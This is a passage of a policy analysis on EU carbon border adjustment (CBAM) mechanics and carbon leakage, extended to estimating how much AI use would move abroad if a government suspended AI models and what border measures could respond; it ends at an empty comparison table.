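| 30 September | Importers must declare their 2026 imports and surrender the certificates |
| 31 October | Deadline for asking the authorities to buy back spare certificates |
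| 1 November | The Commission cancels any unused certificates for 2026 imports without compensation |

Someone who imported steel in January 2026 may therefore pay the charge twenty months later. The quarterly holding requirement, which begins in 2027 and takes the free-allocation adjustment into account, shortens this delay. If an importer brings in 10,000 tonnes of the coil in the first quarter of 2027, it will owe about 6,985 certificates and need to hold half of them, about 3,490, by the end of March. The requirement probably also limits the EU's losses if an importer goes bankrupt before September. The original rule required 80%, which would have tied up more of importers' money.

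The authorities buy back an importer's spare certificates at the price it paid, but normally no more than the number the quarterly rule required it to hold. An importer therefore can't profit by selling certificates back after the carbon price rises, and may lose money if it buys far too many.

The declaration lists the quantity of each type of goods, their embedded emissions and the number of certificates due. The Commission compares it with customs records, and officials can review it for up to four years after the year in which the declaration was due. These checks should easily catch an importer that declares 5,000 tonnes when customs recorded 8,000. A false emissions figure from a distant steelworks is harder to detect, and the EU relies mainly on the verifier to catch it.

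An importer pays the same penalty for each certificate it fails to surrender as an EU firm pays for each missing allowance. It must still surrender the certificate, so it cannot save money by paying the penalty instead. National authorities can reduce the penalty if the shortfall occurred because the foreign producer, the verifier or the certifier supplied wrong information.

The penalty for importing without authorisation is normally three to five times as high per certificate. An importer penalised simply for exceeding the 50-tonne limit then owes no certificates for those goods, and the authorities can be more lenient if it exceeded the limit by no more than 10%. If an importer seriously or repeatedly fails to surrender certificates, the authorities must revoke its authorisation. Customs officers must then refuse its covered goods unless an exemption applies.

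## Checking whether a carbon border charge works

No importer has yet surrendered a CBAM certificate, so nobody can measure how payment affects leakage. For now, officials have to judge the charge by its known gaps, by models, and by what companies and governments did while they waited for it.

The charge can fail to prevent leakage in four ways. Foreign producers can send the EU their cleanest goods and sell the rest elsewhere, turn covered metal into finished goods that CBAM doesn't cover, or report false emissions figures. EU producers can also lose sales outside the EU, where the charge doesn't apply.

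### Resource shuffling

Resource shuffling means sending existing low-carbon output to the regulated market and the rest elsewhere. Suppose a foreign company has two steel plants that each make 100 tonnes of steel a year. The cleaner plant emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the dirtier one emits 2. At first, each plant sells half its steel to the EU. The company then switches to supplying the EU only from the cleaner plant.

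The table uses an invented certificate price of €80 and assumes that free allowances have ended, as they will in 2034.

| | Before shuffling | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| EU imports from the cleaner plant | 50 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| EU imports from the dirtier plant | 50 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| Emissions embedded in EU imports | 150 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Charge paid at the EU border | €12,000 | €8,000 |
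| Emissions embedded in steel sold elsewhere | 150 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Total emissions of the two plants | 300 tonnes | 300 tonnes |

The average charge falls by a third, from €120 a tonne of steel to €80, and EU statistics show cleaner imports, but neither plant has changed how it makes steel. The lower charge also leaves EU steelworks with less protection against their rival.

Shuffling lowers the emissions per tonne of the steel a country sends to the EU, but not of its steel production as a whole. If the plants had become cleaner, both figures would fall. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know what each plant made and where it sold its steel, which import statistics alone don't show.

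A country can shuffle easily if it has more clean capacity than it needs to supply the EU. If 20% of its steel is low-carbon and it sends 10% of its steel to the EU, it could in principle supply the EU entirely from its cleaner plants. This is harder if those plants make the wrong grades of steel or are far from a port.

Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz report in *The European Union's CBAM* (2024) that the Commission saw this problem before it proposed the charge. Its 2021 impact assessment cited an estimate that shuffling could reach 80% for the covered goods. But the Commission left shuffling out of its main modelling because the amount was so uncertain. Its forecasts therefore probably overstate how effective the charge will be.

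The closest precedent is California's charge on imported electricity. Mehling and colleagues cite research suggesting that avoidance essentially cancelled its environmental benefit. One of the studies they cite, by Caron and colleagues, used a model to forecast importers' behavior rather than measuring it. The estimate from power plant records that about 70% of California's emissions cut leaked is stronger evidence.

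A risk-based access fee for foreign AI providers could invite similar behaviour. A provider might offer its safest system in the country that charges the fee and keep selling riskier ones everywhere else. (This is an inference from the carbon case.)

### Finished goods, false data and lost exports

A charge on steel also raises costs for EU companies that use steel. Suppose a manufacturer in Germany buys a tonne of imported coil with embedded emissions of 2.0 tonnes and makes it into a machine. In 2034, the full charge would add €165 to its costs at the certificate price of late 2026. A manufacturer outside the EU could use the same steel and ship the machine to Germany without paying the charge if CBAM doesn't cover the machine.

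If customers switch from EU-made machines to foreign ones, the EU imports less steel. This could look like a success for CBAM, although the same steelworks is still making the steel. A rise in imports of metal-heavy finished goods while imports of the metal itself fall would be a sign of this switch. Comparing those goods with imported finished goods that contain little metal would help rule out a general rise in demand.

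False data is harder to spot from trade figures. According to the National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), the verification rules generally require a visit to the plant in the first year and at least one every two years after that. Between visits, verifiers can do some of the work remotely. A dishonest producer might therefore go a year without anyone inspecting its plant.

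One warning sign would be a sharp drop in a plant's reported emissions with no change in its fuel or equipment. Another would be customs records showing more steel from a clean plant than it can make, which would suggest that someone is relabelling steel from elsewhere. Officials can check the second more easily because they already hold the records.

The fourth gap is that CBAM charges imports but gives EU producers no refund when they export. At the same certificate price, an EU steelworks that emits as much as the benchmark would pay about €3 in 2026 and €113 in 2034 for the carbon emitted in making a tonne of coil, wherever it sells the coil. A rival with no carbon price at home would pay no carbon charge on coil sold to Egypt, for example.

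CBAM protects EU exporters less well than the free allowances it replaces, which reduced producers' costs on exports as well as on home sales. If this causes leakage, EU exports of covered goods would fall while home sales hold up, and producers without a carbon price would take the lost customers. Kuusi and Wang estimate that the ETS reduced the value of exports by about 8% even with free allowances, so this gap in protection looks serious.

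### What the EU has agreed to change

In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes aimed at all four gaps. ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* describes the package. From 2028, the proposal would have extended the charge to 180 more products made largely of steel or aluminium. More than 90% of these were industrial goods, and about 6% were household products.

The Commission also wanted to close a loophole for scrap. CBAM does not cover scrap, so metal made from it is counted as having none of the emissions from the original production. A factory could melt down offcuts of new, high-carbon aluminium and sell the result as low-carbon metal. The proposal would allow the EU to count the original emissions for factory scrap that has never been part of a used product.

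The Commission proposed a temporary fund for exporters instead of a refund at the border. It would receive 25% of CBAM revenue in 2028 and 2029 and support goods produced in 2026 and 2027. Producers would have to invest in cutting emissions to qualify. The fund may make up for some lost profit, but it would pay out well after a steelmaker had decided whether to match a foreign rival's price.

The list of products grew during the negotiations. Member states lengthened it in June 2026, and the Parliament's environment committee proposed 457 products in July, according to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026). On 1 December, the two sides announced a provisional deal in the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The deal adds 417 products from 1 January 2028.

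A product qualifies if it meets three conditions, which EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) sets out:

- Carbon costs make up at least 5% of its total cost.
- Imports supply at least 10% of the EU market.
- Making it causes at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

The extension should raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion. The chosen goods are almost 80% steel and aluminium on average. Some products will still fall just outside the new boundary. A manufacturer whose machine has a carbon cost of 4% will pay more for its covered parts and compete with imports that are exempt from the charge.

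SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that the deal also gives the Commission stronger powers against "harmful resource shuffling". SteelOrbis' *EU strengthens CBAM with broader product coverage and stricter compliance rules* describes an earlier text, apparently the Council's negotiating position from June, that shows how such powers might work. That text would have let the Commission identify high-risk combinations of product and country, demand more evidence from importers, and set special conditions for using a plant's own emissions data.

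In the example with two steelworks, the Commission could perhaps reject the cleaner plant's emissions figure and charge the importer on a default value. That would remove the reward for shuffling. It would also penalise a plant that had always supplied Europe and had invested in clean equipment to do so, which may be why the text covers only "harmful" shuffling.

From 1 July 2028, online and other distance sellers, rather than EU consumers, will have to surrender certificates for covered goods whatever the value of the sale. This should stop sellers from avoiding the charge by splitting a large delivery into small parcels.

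The deal would also let the EU suspend the charge on particular goods in serious and unforeseen circumstances, or after a sustained rise in prices. According to an analyst quoted in Silva (2026), *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, the price exemption requires prices to stay 62% above the five-year average import price for six months, and the EU can use it for at most one year in ten. If steel normally cost €700 a tonne, the price would have to exceed €1,134. Even the full charge of €165 would be far too small to raise the price that much alone, so the exemption should be rare.

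Makers of cars, farm machinery and municipal equipment warned that applying the charge to complex goods could make the data problem worse. If importers can't get verified emissions figures for every component, they will have to use default values, which may be too high. These manufacturers have an interest in avoiding the charge, but their concern is reasonable for a machine with parts from dozens of suppliers.

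Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. They have not yet published the legal text or the list of products, so companies can't be certain which goods it covers.

### What the models predict

In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues pooled, a border adjustment lowers the leakage rate by 7.85 percentage points. That would reduce their mean rate of 27% to about 19%. If a policy cut domestic emissions by 100 million tonnes, emissions abroad would then rise by about 19 million tonnes instead of 27 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that such measures "cannot fully eliminate carbon leakage".

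This result comes from models of many different schemes, most of which assume simpler charges than CBAM. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) models CBAM itself. Its model covers 44 sectors in 32 countries, with the remaining countries grouped together, and tracks the materials each sector buys from the others. It compares the 2024 world economy with and without the charge. One version applies the charge to CBAM's original goods, and another applies it to every sector in the ETS.

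| Modelled change in emissions | Original CBAM goods | All ETS sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded in goods the EU imports directly | −4.73% | −8.84% |
| Embedded in those goods and their supply chains | −2.96% | −5.19% |
| In countries without a national carbon market | −0.07% | −0.19% |

The second row is smaller than the first because EU companies switch to materials that CBAM doesn't cover, some of which need carbon-intensive inputs. For example, the EU's oil refining sector grows when the charge covers only the original goods and shrinks when it also covers refining. A broader charge prevents some of this switching, but it can't cover every input in the supply chain.

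The last row shows the effect on emissions abroad, which Walczak and colleagues call leakage. It isn't a leakage rate, because they don't divide it by a cut in EU emissions. The percentages are tiny partly because these countries emit so much for reasons unrelated to Europe. If they emitted 10 billion tonnes a year, a fall of 0.19% would be 19 million tonnes.

The model probably overstates the effect in one respect. It represents each sector in each country by a single typical firm, so Indian steel, for example, has only one emissions figure. A country in the model therefore can't send steel from its cleaner plants to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. But the model also leaves out the possibility that governments respond by adopting a carbon price, which could make the real effect larger.

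A border charge can do little about leakage through fuel prices, because much of what foreign users make with the cheaper fuel never reaches the EU. A Vietnamese steelworks that exports to the EU would pay only for the emissions from the steel it sells there, and could burn cheaper coal to make steel for other customers without paying the charge.

This limits what even a perfect charge could achieve. If a leakage rate of 25% consisted of 10 points from lost sales and 15 from fuel prices (invented figures), a charge that prevented every lost sale would still leave a rate of 15%. Mehling and colleagues cite research suggesting that fuel prices may be the largest source of leakage. They add that CBAM could increase this kind of leakage because it lets the EU end free allowances. Ending them raises the cost of burning fuel in Europe, which could push more fuel use abroad.

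The size of this effect is uncertain. Only two of the modelling studies in Chen and colleagues' analysis separated it from other kinds of leakage. Both found it smaller than leakage through trade, but they covered only leakage within a single country and left out the international fuel market, where the effect should be largest.

### What happened before importers had to pay

The Commission's review of CBAM's reporting period, *the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), found that importers used actual emissions data for 8% of imports in late 2023 and about 53% in the second quarter of 2025. For consignments of more than 1,000 tonnes, the share rose from 25–31% in the first three quarters to at least 90%.

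Most of the increase came in the third quarter of 2024, just after the EU stopped letting importers use default values freely. The figures therefore show that large importers could get data from their suppliers when the rules required it, but not that the suppliers became cleaner. Independent verifiers also hadn't checked the data, since verification became compulsory only in 2026.

The review also gives a baseline for later comparisons. Importers reported goods with embedded emissions of about 167 million tonnes in 2024, excluding electricity. Iron and steel accounted for 102.5 million tonnes and aluminium for 38.4 million. But many reports used default values based on global averages, so if the total for 2026 is lower, part of the fall may come from better data.

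The European Commission says the prospect of the charge has already started to reduce the emissions embedded in imports. The Commission's most specific evidence is a study of Indian steel exporters by Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues. Firms with emissions per tonne close to or below the EU average kept their export volumes stable and raised their prices by 2% to 3%. Prices at high-emission firms fell by about 9%.

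One would expect this if European buyers were preparing for the charge, because steel from a high-emission plant would soon cost them more to import. It is encouraging evidence that buyers respond to the emissions of individual plants. But lower prices don't by themselves reduce emissions, and a high-emission firm could have sold more steel in India or the Middle East instead. Resource shuffling could therefore produce the same price pattern.

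Import data for 2026 need similar care. Importers had a reason to bring goods in before 1 January, so a fall in early 2026 could partly reflect purchases moved to late 2025. And because the charge starts so low, stable imports in 2026 would be weak evidence about later years.

A better test would compare goods and countries that face different charges. If CBAM is working, EU imports from high-emission plants should fall relative to imports from cleaner ones, and the high-emission plants' total output should fall too. If their output stays the same and only their customers change, the charge has redirected trade without cutting emissions.

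### Whether CBAM spread carbon pricing

CBAM could also reduce leakage by persuading other countries to price carbon, since importers can deduct the carbon price a producer has paid at home. Mehling and colleagues think this may be CBAM's most important effect. They note that CBAM itself would cover at most 0.6% of world emissions, while new or expanded schemes in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam could cover a further 12.5%.

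The evidence that CBAM caused these schemes is clearest for Turkey, which said in its official economic programme for 2024 to 2026 that it would design its emissions trading system to be compatible with CBAM. Turkey also had an obvious reason to act, because it was the second-largest supplier of CBAM goods by weight in the reporting period. In Taiwan, CBAM contributed to a carbon pricing law passed in 2023, which also provides for its own border charge.

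China is a less certain case. It decided to extend its existing carbon market to match the sectors in CBAM, which suggests that CBAM influenced the choice, but it might have added heavy industry anyway. For Brazil, India, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, Mehling and colleagues rely largely on press reports that cite officials or others involved, and officials may find it convenient to blame the EU for an unpopular charge.

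Several governments sped up long-delayed carbon pricing plans after the EU announced CBAM, often with start dates close to 2026. The timing is consistent with CBAM having influenced them but doesn't prove that it did. Many had also made commitments under the Paris Agreement, and the World Bank had spent well over $100 million helping countries prepare for carbon pricing. Mehling and colleagues reply that this help had produced only modest results for more than a decade, so something else must have changed. That is a fair point, but such preparation could also take a decade to produce results.

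Uruguay converted existing fuel taxes into a carbon price, although it exports mainly farm and forestry products, which CBAM doesn't cover. CBAM is unlikely to have been its main reason for doing so, and at least some of the recent growth in carbon pricing would therefore probably have happened without CBAM.

A proper test would compare countries that sell a lot of covered goods to the EU with similar countries that sell few, before and after the Commission proposed CBAM in 2021. If CBAM had an effect, the first group should have adopted carbon pricing sooner and applied it mainly to steel, cement and the other covered goods. Mehling and colleagues document individual cases but don't make this comparison, and they accept that CBAM may not have caused every scheme. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that CBAM affected the design of Turkey's and Taiwan's schemes and probably the timing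 of several others.

Counting new schemes can also exaggerate the effect. A government could relabel an existing fuel tax as a carbon price, which would give producers no new reason to cut emissions. The carbon price that producers actually pay is a better measure than the number of countries with a scheme.

If the new schemes do impose a real price, they could reduce leakage substantially. In the models that Chen and colleagues pooled, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. On that basis, covering the full 12.5% would lower it by about 6 points, nearly as much as a border adjustment does directly. If CBAM were responsible for only a quarter of the expansion, it would account for about 1.5 of those points.

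## Estimating how much AI use would move abroad

Officials forecasting AI leakage lack records comparable to the EU's trade and company data. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took two models off the market for 19 days, and no government seems to have suspended a whole class of AI systems. Forecasters therefore have to rely on evidence about substitutes, prices and computing capacity, and they have to decide what to count.

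### What to count

Economists measure carbon leakage in tonnes of carbon dioxide. For AI, an official could count users, tokens (the units of text a model processes), spending, computing power or research, and the same suspension can have a different leakage rate on each measure.

In a hypothetical country, domestic AI services have 100 customers. Ninety are light users who each process 1 million tokens a month, and ten are software companies that each process 50 million. They all pay $10 per million tokens. After a suspension, 18 light users and 8 software companies move to foreign services and process as many tokens as before. The foreign services charge 75% less and need half as much computing power per token. Domestic developers also drop 20 research projects, and foreign laboratories take up 2 of them.

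| What the official counts | Lost at home | Gained abroad | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Tokens a month | 590 million | 418 million | 71% |
| Spending a month | $5,900 | $1,045 | 18% |
| Computing power (domestic use = 100) | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Research projects | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The leakage rate is high when measured in tokens, because the heaviest users are the most likely to leave, but low when measured in spending, because the foreign services are cheap. None of these rates measures risk, since a few requests to a dangerous system may pose more risk than millions to a safe one.

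Tokens are probably the best measure for an order that stops services because they track the amount of use most closely, though a model that reasons at length uses more tokens for the same job. Spending and computing power are worse for comparisons over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. With prices falling that fast, a country could send more work abroad every year and still spend less on it.

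Computing power matters more if the government is worried about where companies build and run their models. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that taxes on data centres encourage firms to move computation to places with lower taxes, while consumption is harder to move. If an order covered only domestic data centres, a company could keep all its customers and serve them from abroad. Leakage of computing power would then be 100%.

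Research can continue on much less hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past improvements in AI methods and calculates how many of them could still have been developed under various limits on computing power. One of these limits would allow each owner about five H100s, a widely used AI chip. The paper concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in AI methods dramatically. An official who counted only the chips that moved abroad could therefore miss a good deal of research that moved with a few people.

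### Three routes out of a suspension

AI use can move abroad fastest when users switch to a foreign provider. A person opens a new account, or a company connects its software to a different service, and the foreign provider's traffic rises. This is the AI counterpart of domestic steel or cement producers losing sales to foreign competitors.

Users can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions of these models on ordinary consumer hardware, so no cloud provider sees the use. This use hasn't moved abroad, because the computer is still in the country. It belongs in the estimate because the order didn't stop it, but an official should report it separately.

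Developers take longer to leave, since they have to move staff, find electricity and install chips. Relocation is also easy to count twice, because if a developer moves abroad and wins back its old customers, those customers' tokens already count as use of a foreign service. Relocation should therefore have its own estimate, in researchers or computing power, and shouldn't be added to the figure for use.

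### Applying the checklist

Five conditions that favour leakage emerged from the contrast between European industry and American electricity. AI services meet most of them, though the evidence is better for some conditions than for others.

Companies can provide AI to users abroad at almost no cost, and most countries already rely on AI run elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research which found that only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips AI needs.

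Foreign developers can clearly supply AI, but how much unused capacity they have is uncertain. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced the open release of its most advanced model shortly after Anthropic disabled its models. By the end of June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open-weight models, according to James (2026) in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. GLM-5.2 relies on Chinese-made Huawei chips, so an American order to cut off chip supplies would not necessarily have stopped it.

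The best figures on actual use come from OpenRouter, a platform through which software can send requests to many companies' models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 but exceeded 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, and reached 46% at times. This shows that providers of Chinese models could take on a lot of new work quickly, but not that the work went to China, because a company anywhere can host an open-weight model. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most AI users, because the platform is designed for switching.

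**Close substitutes.** In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap is also a rough measure of what users give up by downloading a model. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It narrowed sharply on several tests in 2024, but Thorbecke thought it was widening among the best models in 2026.

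Eight months may not matter much to most users. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. In those three days, 82% of the code changes they proposed with Anthropic's tools named Fable 5. During the suspension, 1% named Fable 5 and 75% named Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The developers proposed about 5 changes a day both before Fable 5 was released and during the suspension. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

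Acceptance is a weak test of quality, because the developers themselves had accepted 95% of the changes in a sample of 2,019. The finding could imply either less or more leakage, depending on whether a suspension leaves a slightly weaker domestic model available. If it does, most users may stay with that model. If it doesn't, they may find a foreign model eight months behind the frontier good enough.

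Switching between AI models can be easy. Hua's developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day of the order, but they only had to select another model from the same company. The Decoder reports a larger move by Lindy, a start-up that shifted all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude models to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to save money. An OpenRouter employee said that Chinese open-source models cost 60% to 90% less. Given that price gap, some customers will already have been considering leaving before any suspension.

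European steelworks had a reason to stay because they lost their free emissions allowances if they closed. Customers of a suspended AI service have nothing more to lose by going abroad, unless their government offers them something for staying, such as cheap access to a permitted domestic system.

### Why the small European estimates don't carry over

The 14% ceiling from the study of multinational companies reflects a low carbon price softened by free allowances. A suspension is closer to an infinitely high price with no allowances, so applying that ceiling to AI would be a mistake.

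A suspension can have a higher leakage rate than a carbon price even if customers respond to both in the same way. Suppose a carbon price cuts a steel industry's emissions by 100 tonnes, 80 through cleaner production and 20 through lost sales. Foreign steelworks pick up three quarters of the lost sales and emit 15 tonnes making the steel, so the leakage rate is 15%. A suspended AI service can't stay open and become cleaner, so all the use that the suspension ends is lost sales. If three quarters of those customers also switched to foreign suppliers, the leakage rate would be 75%.

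This shows that the carbon leakage rate can be low even when most of the lost customers go abroad. It isn't a forecast, since users may give up an AI service more readily than builders give up steel.

The American electricity studies are a closer match, because buyers of power can also switch suppliers almost at once. The estimate of about 70% for California gives officials a reason to take high leakage rates seriously, but nothing more, because domestic plants kept running under California's carbon price.

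Some methods from carbon leakage research also apply to AI. Researchers could compare users affected by an order with similar users who aren't, as Hua did with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. They couldn't make this comparison within a country that suspended a whole class of systems, because no users there would be unaffected.

### What could keep leakage low

Foreign providers might not have enough computing power to take over all the suspended use. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, 25 of them outside the United States. If an American suspension stopped services that use 30 units and a fifth of foreign capacity were idle (both figures are invented), foreign providers could take over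 only 5 units, or 17% of the suspended use. If their models needed half as much computing power per token as the suspended ones, they could take over 33%.

The limit would be looser if owners of idle American data centres could rent them to foreign providers. The limit would hardly matter for a small country. If a country that uses 1 unit suspended its services, the 5 idle units abroad would be more than enough to replace them.

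Contracts do less to stop customers from switching to foreign suppliers in AI than in electricity. A customer with a two-year contract has little reason to wait for a supplier that may not deliver. But a large company would still have to negotiate with a new supplier and check its security, which could take longer than a short suspension.

Data rules may prevent a bank or hospital from sending personal records to a foreign service, but they don't prevent it from running a downloaded model on its own computers, because the records stay there. Strict data rules may therefore shift some leakage from foreign services to downloaded models instead of stopping it.

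Finally, many people may stop using AI during a suspension. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals can manage without it, and a company that expects the service back in three weeks can postpone some work. Stopping is more plausible in a short suspension than in a two-year one, so a forecast should specify the period it covers.

Others will keep using AI even if the rules forbid it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey doesn't show how many employees did so, and breaking an employer's rule is different from breaking the law, but the result suggests that officials shouldn't assume full compliance.

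### Would developers relocate?

AI companies have warned that strict rules will drive development abroad. Abiri (2025) collects several of these warnings in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues against them. Abiri reports that OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. In a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI said that investment and talent would go where the rules encourage AI development. Tech Nation, which represents British technology start-ups, reported that 43% of the founders it surveyed were considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. Anthropic also warned that American developers might have to relocate, but its concern was electricity supply, so this isn't evidence about safety rules.

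Abiri replies that well-designed rules need not slow companies down. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, so a developer that moved there would not escape oversight. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that Europe lags in technology mainly because of its capital markets, bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and labour rules. British financial firms that completed a supervised testing scheme later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

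Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The firms that completed the British scheme may already have been better than their peers. A survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. Abiri acknowledges that much of the remaining research concerns environmental regulation, so the argument rests partly on the same kind of evidence as the carbon studies.

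The larger problem is that Abiri is defending rules under which companies can keep selling, whereas a suspension would cut off a developer's domestic revenue altogether. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules can do real damage. Abiri's argument is a good reason to doubt that ordinary safety rules will cause an exodus, but it doesn't settle what a long suspension would do.

The companies' warnings resemble those of the steel and cement producers. Both came from firms that stood to gain from lighter rules, while governments were deciding what the rules should be. The founders who were considering a move are like the managers who said that carbon pricing would make them consider shrinking their European operations. Considering a move does not commit a company to making one. In 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if the EU's regulations were too strict, but OpenAI still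 serves customers there.

BCG predicted an 80% loss of clinker production at a carbon price of €25. OpenAI's warning, as Abiri reports it, has no such figure, so it is harder to test. Bornstein and Bedi, who would give AI companies free computing allowances to stop them from relocating, are more careful and call their prediction of relocation a surmise.

The industrial warnings haven't come true, but cement makers never faced full auctioning without protection, so that record is not a reason to dismiss the AI warnings. Those are also untested, since AI developers have never faced a long suspension. An official could ask a company that threatens to leave how many researchers and chips it would move, by what date, and where it would find the electricity.

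How much AI use moves abroad also depends on what the order prohibits. If it stops every company from serving domestic users, a developer has little reason to move, because it couldn't serve those users from abroad either. It has a much stronger reason to move if the order also stops development. The June order was unusual in that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred foreign nationals from using the two models even if they worked for Anthropic. A company with many foreign researchers might respond to a lasting order of that kind by building its next model in another country.

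### An example with 100 units

Suppose domestic services supply 100 units of use before a suspension, where a unit might be a billion tokens a month. Afterwards, 30 units move to foreign services, 10 move to downloaded models and 60 stop. The 60 include work that people now do without AI or with weaker domestic systems that the order still permits. The leakage rate is:

L = (30 + 10) ÷ 100 = 40%

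If the official leaves out downloaded models because they run inside the country, the rate is 30%. All these figures are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change. The last two rows divide the units that don't stop between foreign services and downloaded models in the same proportions as the baseline.

| Case | Foreign services | Downloaded models | Stop | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
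| Baseline | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40% |
| Foreign services are cheap and good | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% |
| Foreign services run short of capacity | 15 | 10 | 75 | 25% |
| Downloaded models become easier to run | 30 | 25 | 45 | 55% |
| Few users have suitable hardware | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% |
| The suspension is short and most users wait | 15 | 5 | 80 | 20% |
| Most users depend on AI for their work | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% |

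Each unit that moves instead of stopping adds one percentage point to the rate, whichever route it takes. The official should therefore put the most effort into estimating the least certain input, which is probably the use of foreign services. A border measure could also reduce this input the most, since it would do little about models that people have already downloaded. If 10 to 60 units could move to foreign services and 5 to 25 to downloaded models, the leakage rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

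A narrower suspension would cause much less leakage, but it would also stop much less AI use. Suppose the order covers only the most advanced models and 75 of the 100 units move to permitted domestic models, roughly the share of work by Hua's developers that went to Opus 4.8. If the other 25 units divide as in the baseline, 7.5 go to foreign services and 2.5 to downloaded models, and the leakage rate is 10%.

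The forecast also has to account for users who were already leaving. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the American restrictions increased interest in open-source models, especially Chinese ones. But Chinese models had passed 30% of OpenRouter's traffic in February, four months before the June order, so the suspension can't explain all of their growth.

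Suppose 10 of the 30 units would have moved to foreign services even without the suspension, because those services were cheaper. The suspension then cuts domestic use by 90 units, not 100. It adds 20 units to foreign services and 10 to downloaded models, so the leakage rate is 30/90, or 33%. To make this correction, the official needs usage figures from well before the government announces the suspension, since some customers will leave as soon as they hear of it.

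## Choosing between a tariff, an access fee and a ban on foreign AI services

A government that expects a suspension to send users abroad can charge foreign AI providers, set conditions for them or ban them. The EU first responded to carbon leakage by giving its own producers free allowances instead, which CBAM is now replacing. One proposal would use free allowances for AI too.

### Why free allowances can't protect a suspension

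Bornstein and Bedi want to limit the computation that companies use to run AI models for customers. A public body would give each large AI company a yearly allowance of electrical power for this purpose. Companies could trade allowances or save them for later years, and a company that used more than it held would pay a heavy penalty. The cap would not cover training, because they think a limit on all computation would harm research.

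The public body would hand out the allowances free, so that companies had less reason to move abroad. It would use a formula much like the EU's:

A = O × B × C

A is a company's allowances, O is the computation it performs, and B is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computation. C is an adjustment that the public body could raise for companies likely to leave. If a company performs 100 units of computation and B and C are both 1, it receives 100 allowances. If its systems need only 0.8 allowances per unit, it uses 80 and can sell the other 20.

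Free allowances still discourage computation, because a company can sell any that it doesn't use. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, the company chooses the amount of computation, x, that best balances performance against cost:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

Here a is the cost of running a unit of computation, b is the price of the allowances it needs, and k describes how quickly performance improves with more computation. If k is 1, a is 0.01 and there is no scheme (b is 0), the company uses 10 units. Raising b to 0.01 reduces this to about 7.1. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula, so a more generous allocation would make the company richer without changing how much computation it runs.

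That result is based on a fixed number of allowances. Under the allocation formula, however, a company that does more computation would later receive more allowances, which would weaken its reason to cut back.

A government can't combine a suspension with free allowances, because an allowance is permission to operate. EU steelworks with free allowances kept making steel, which was acceptable because each tonne of emissions still had a price. If a government suspended a class of AI services and then gave providers free allowances for 60% of their former use, that 60% would continue, and the suspension would have become a cap.

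A government could compensate suspended companies without letting them sell. For example, it could pay them a grant that they would lose if they moved their researchers abroad, much as EU steelworks lost their free allowances if they closed. This is an inference from the carbon case. The grant might keep developers in the country, but their customers could still open accounts with foreign providers. To stop that, the government needs a measure that applies to foreign services.

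### What each measure would charge or forbid

The table compares four measures. Its entries are inferences from carbon charges, digital taxes and AI regulation, because no government seems to have used any of the four measures to protect an AI suspension.

| Measure | What the government charges or forbids | Who collects or enforces | Data needed | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
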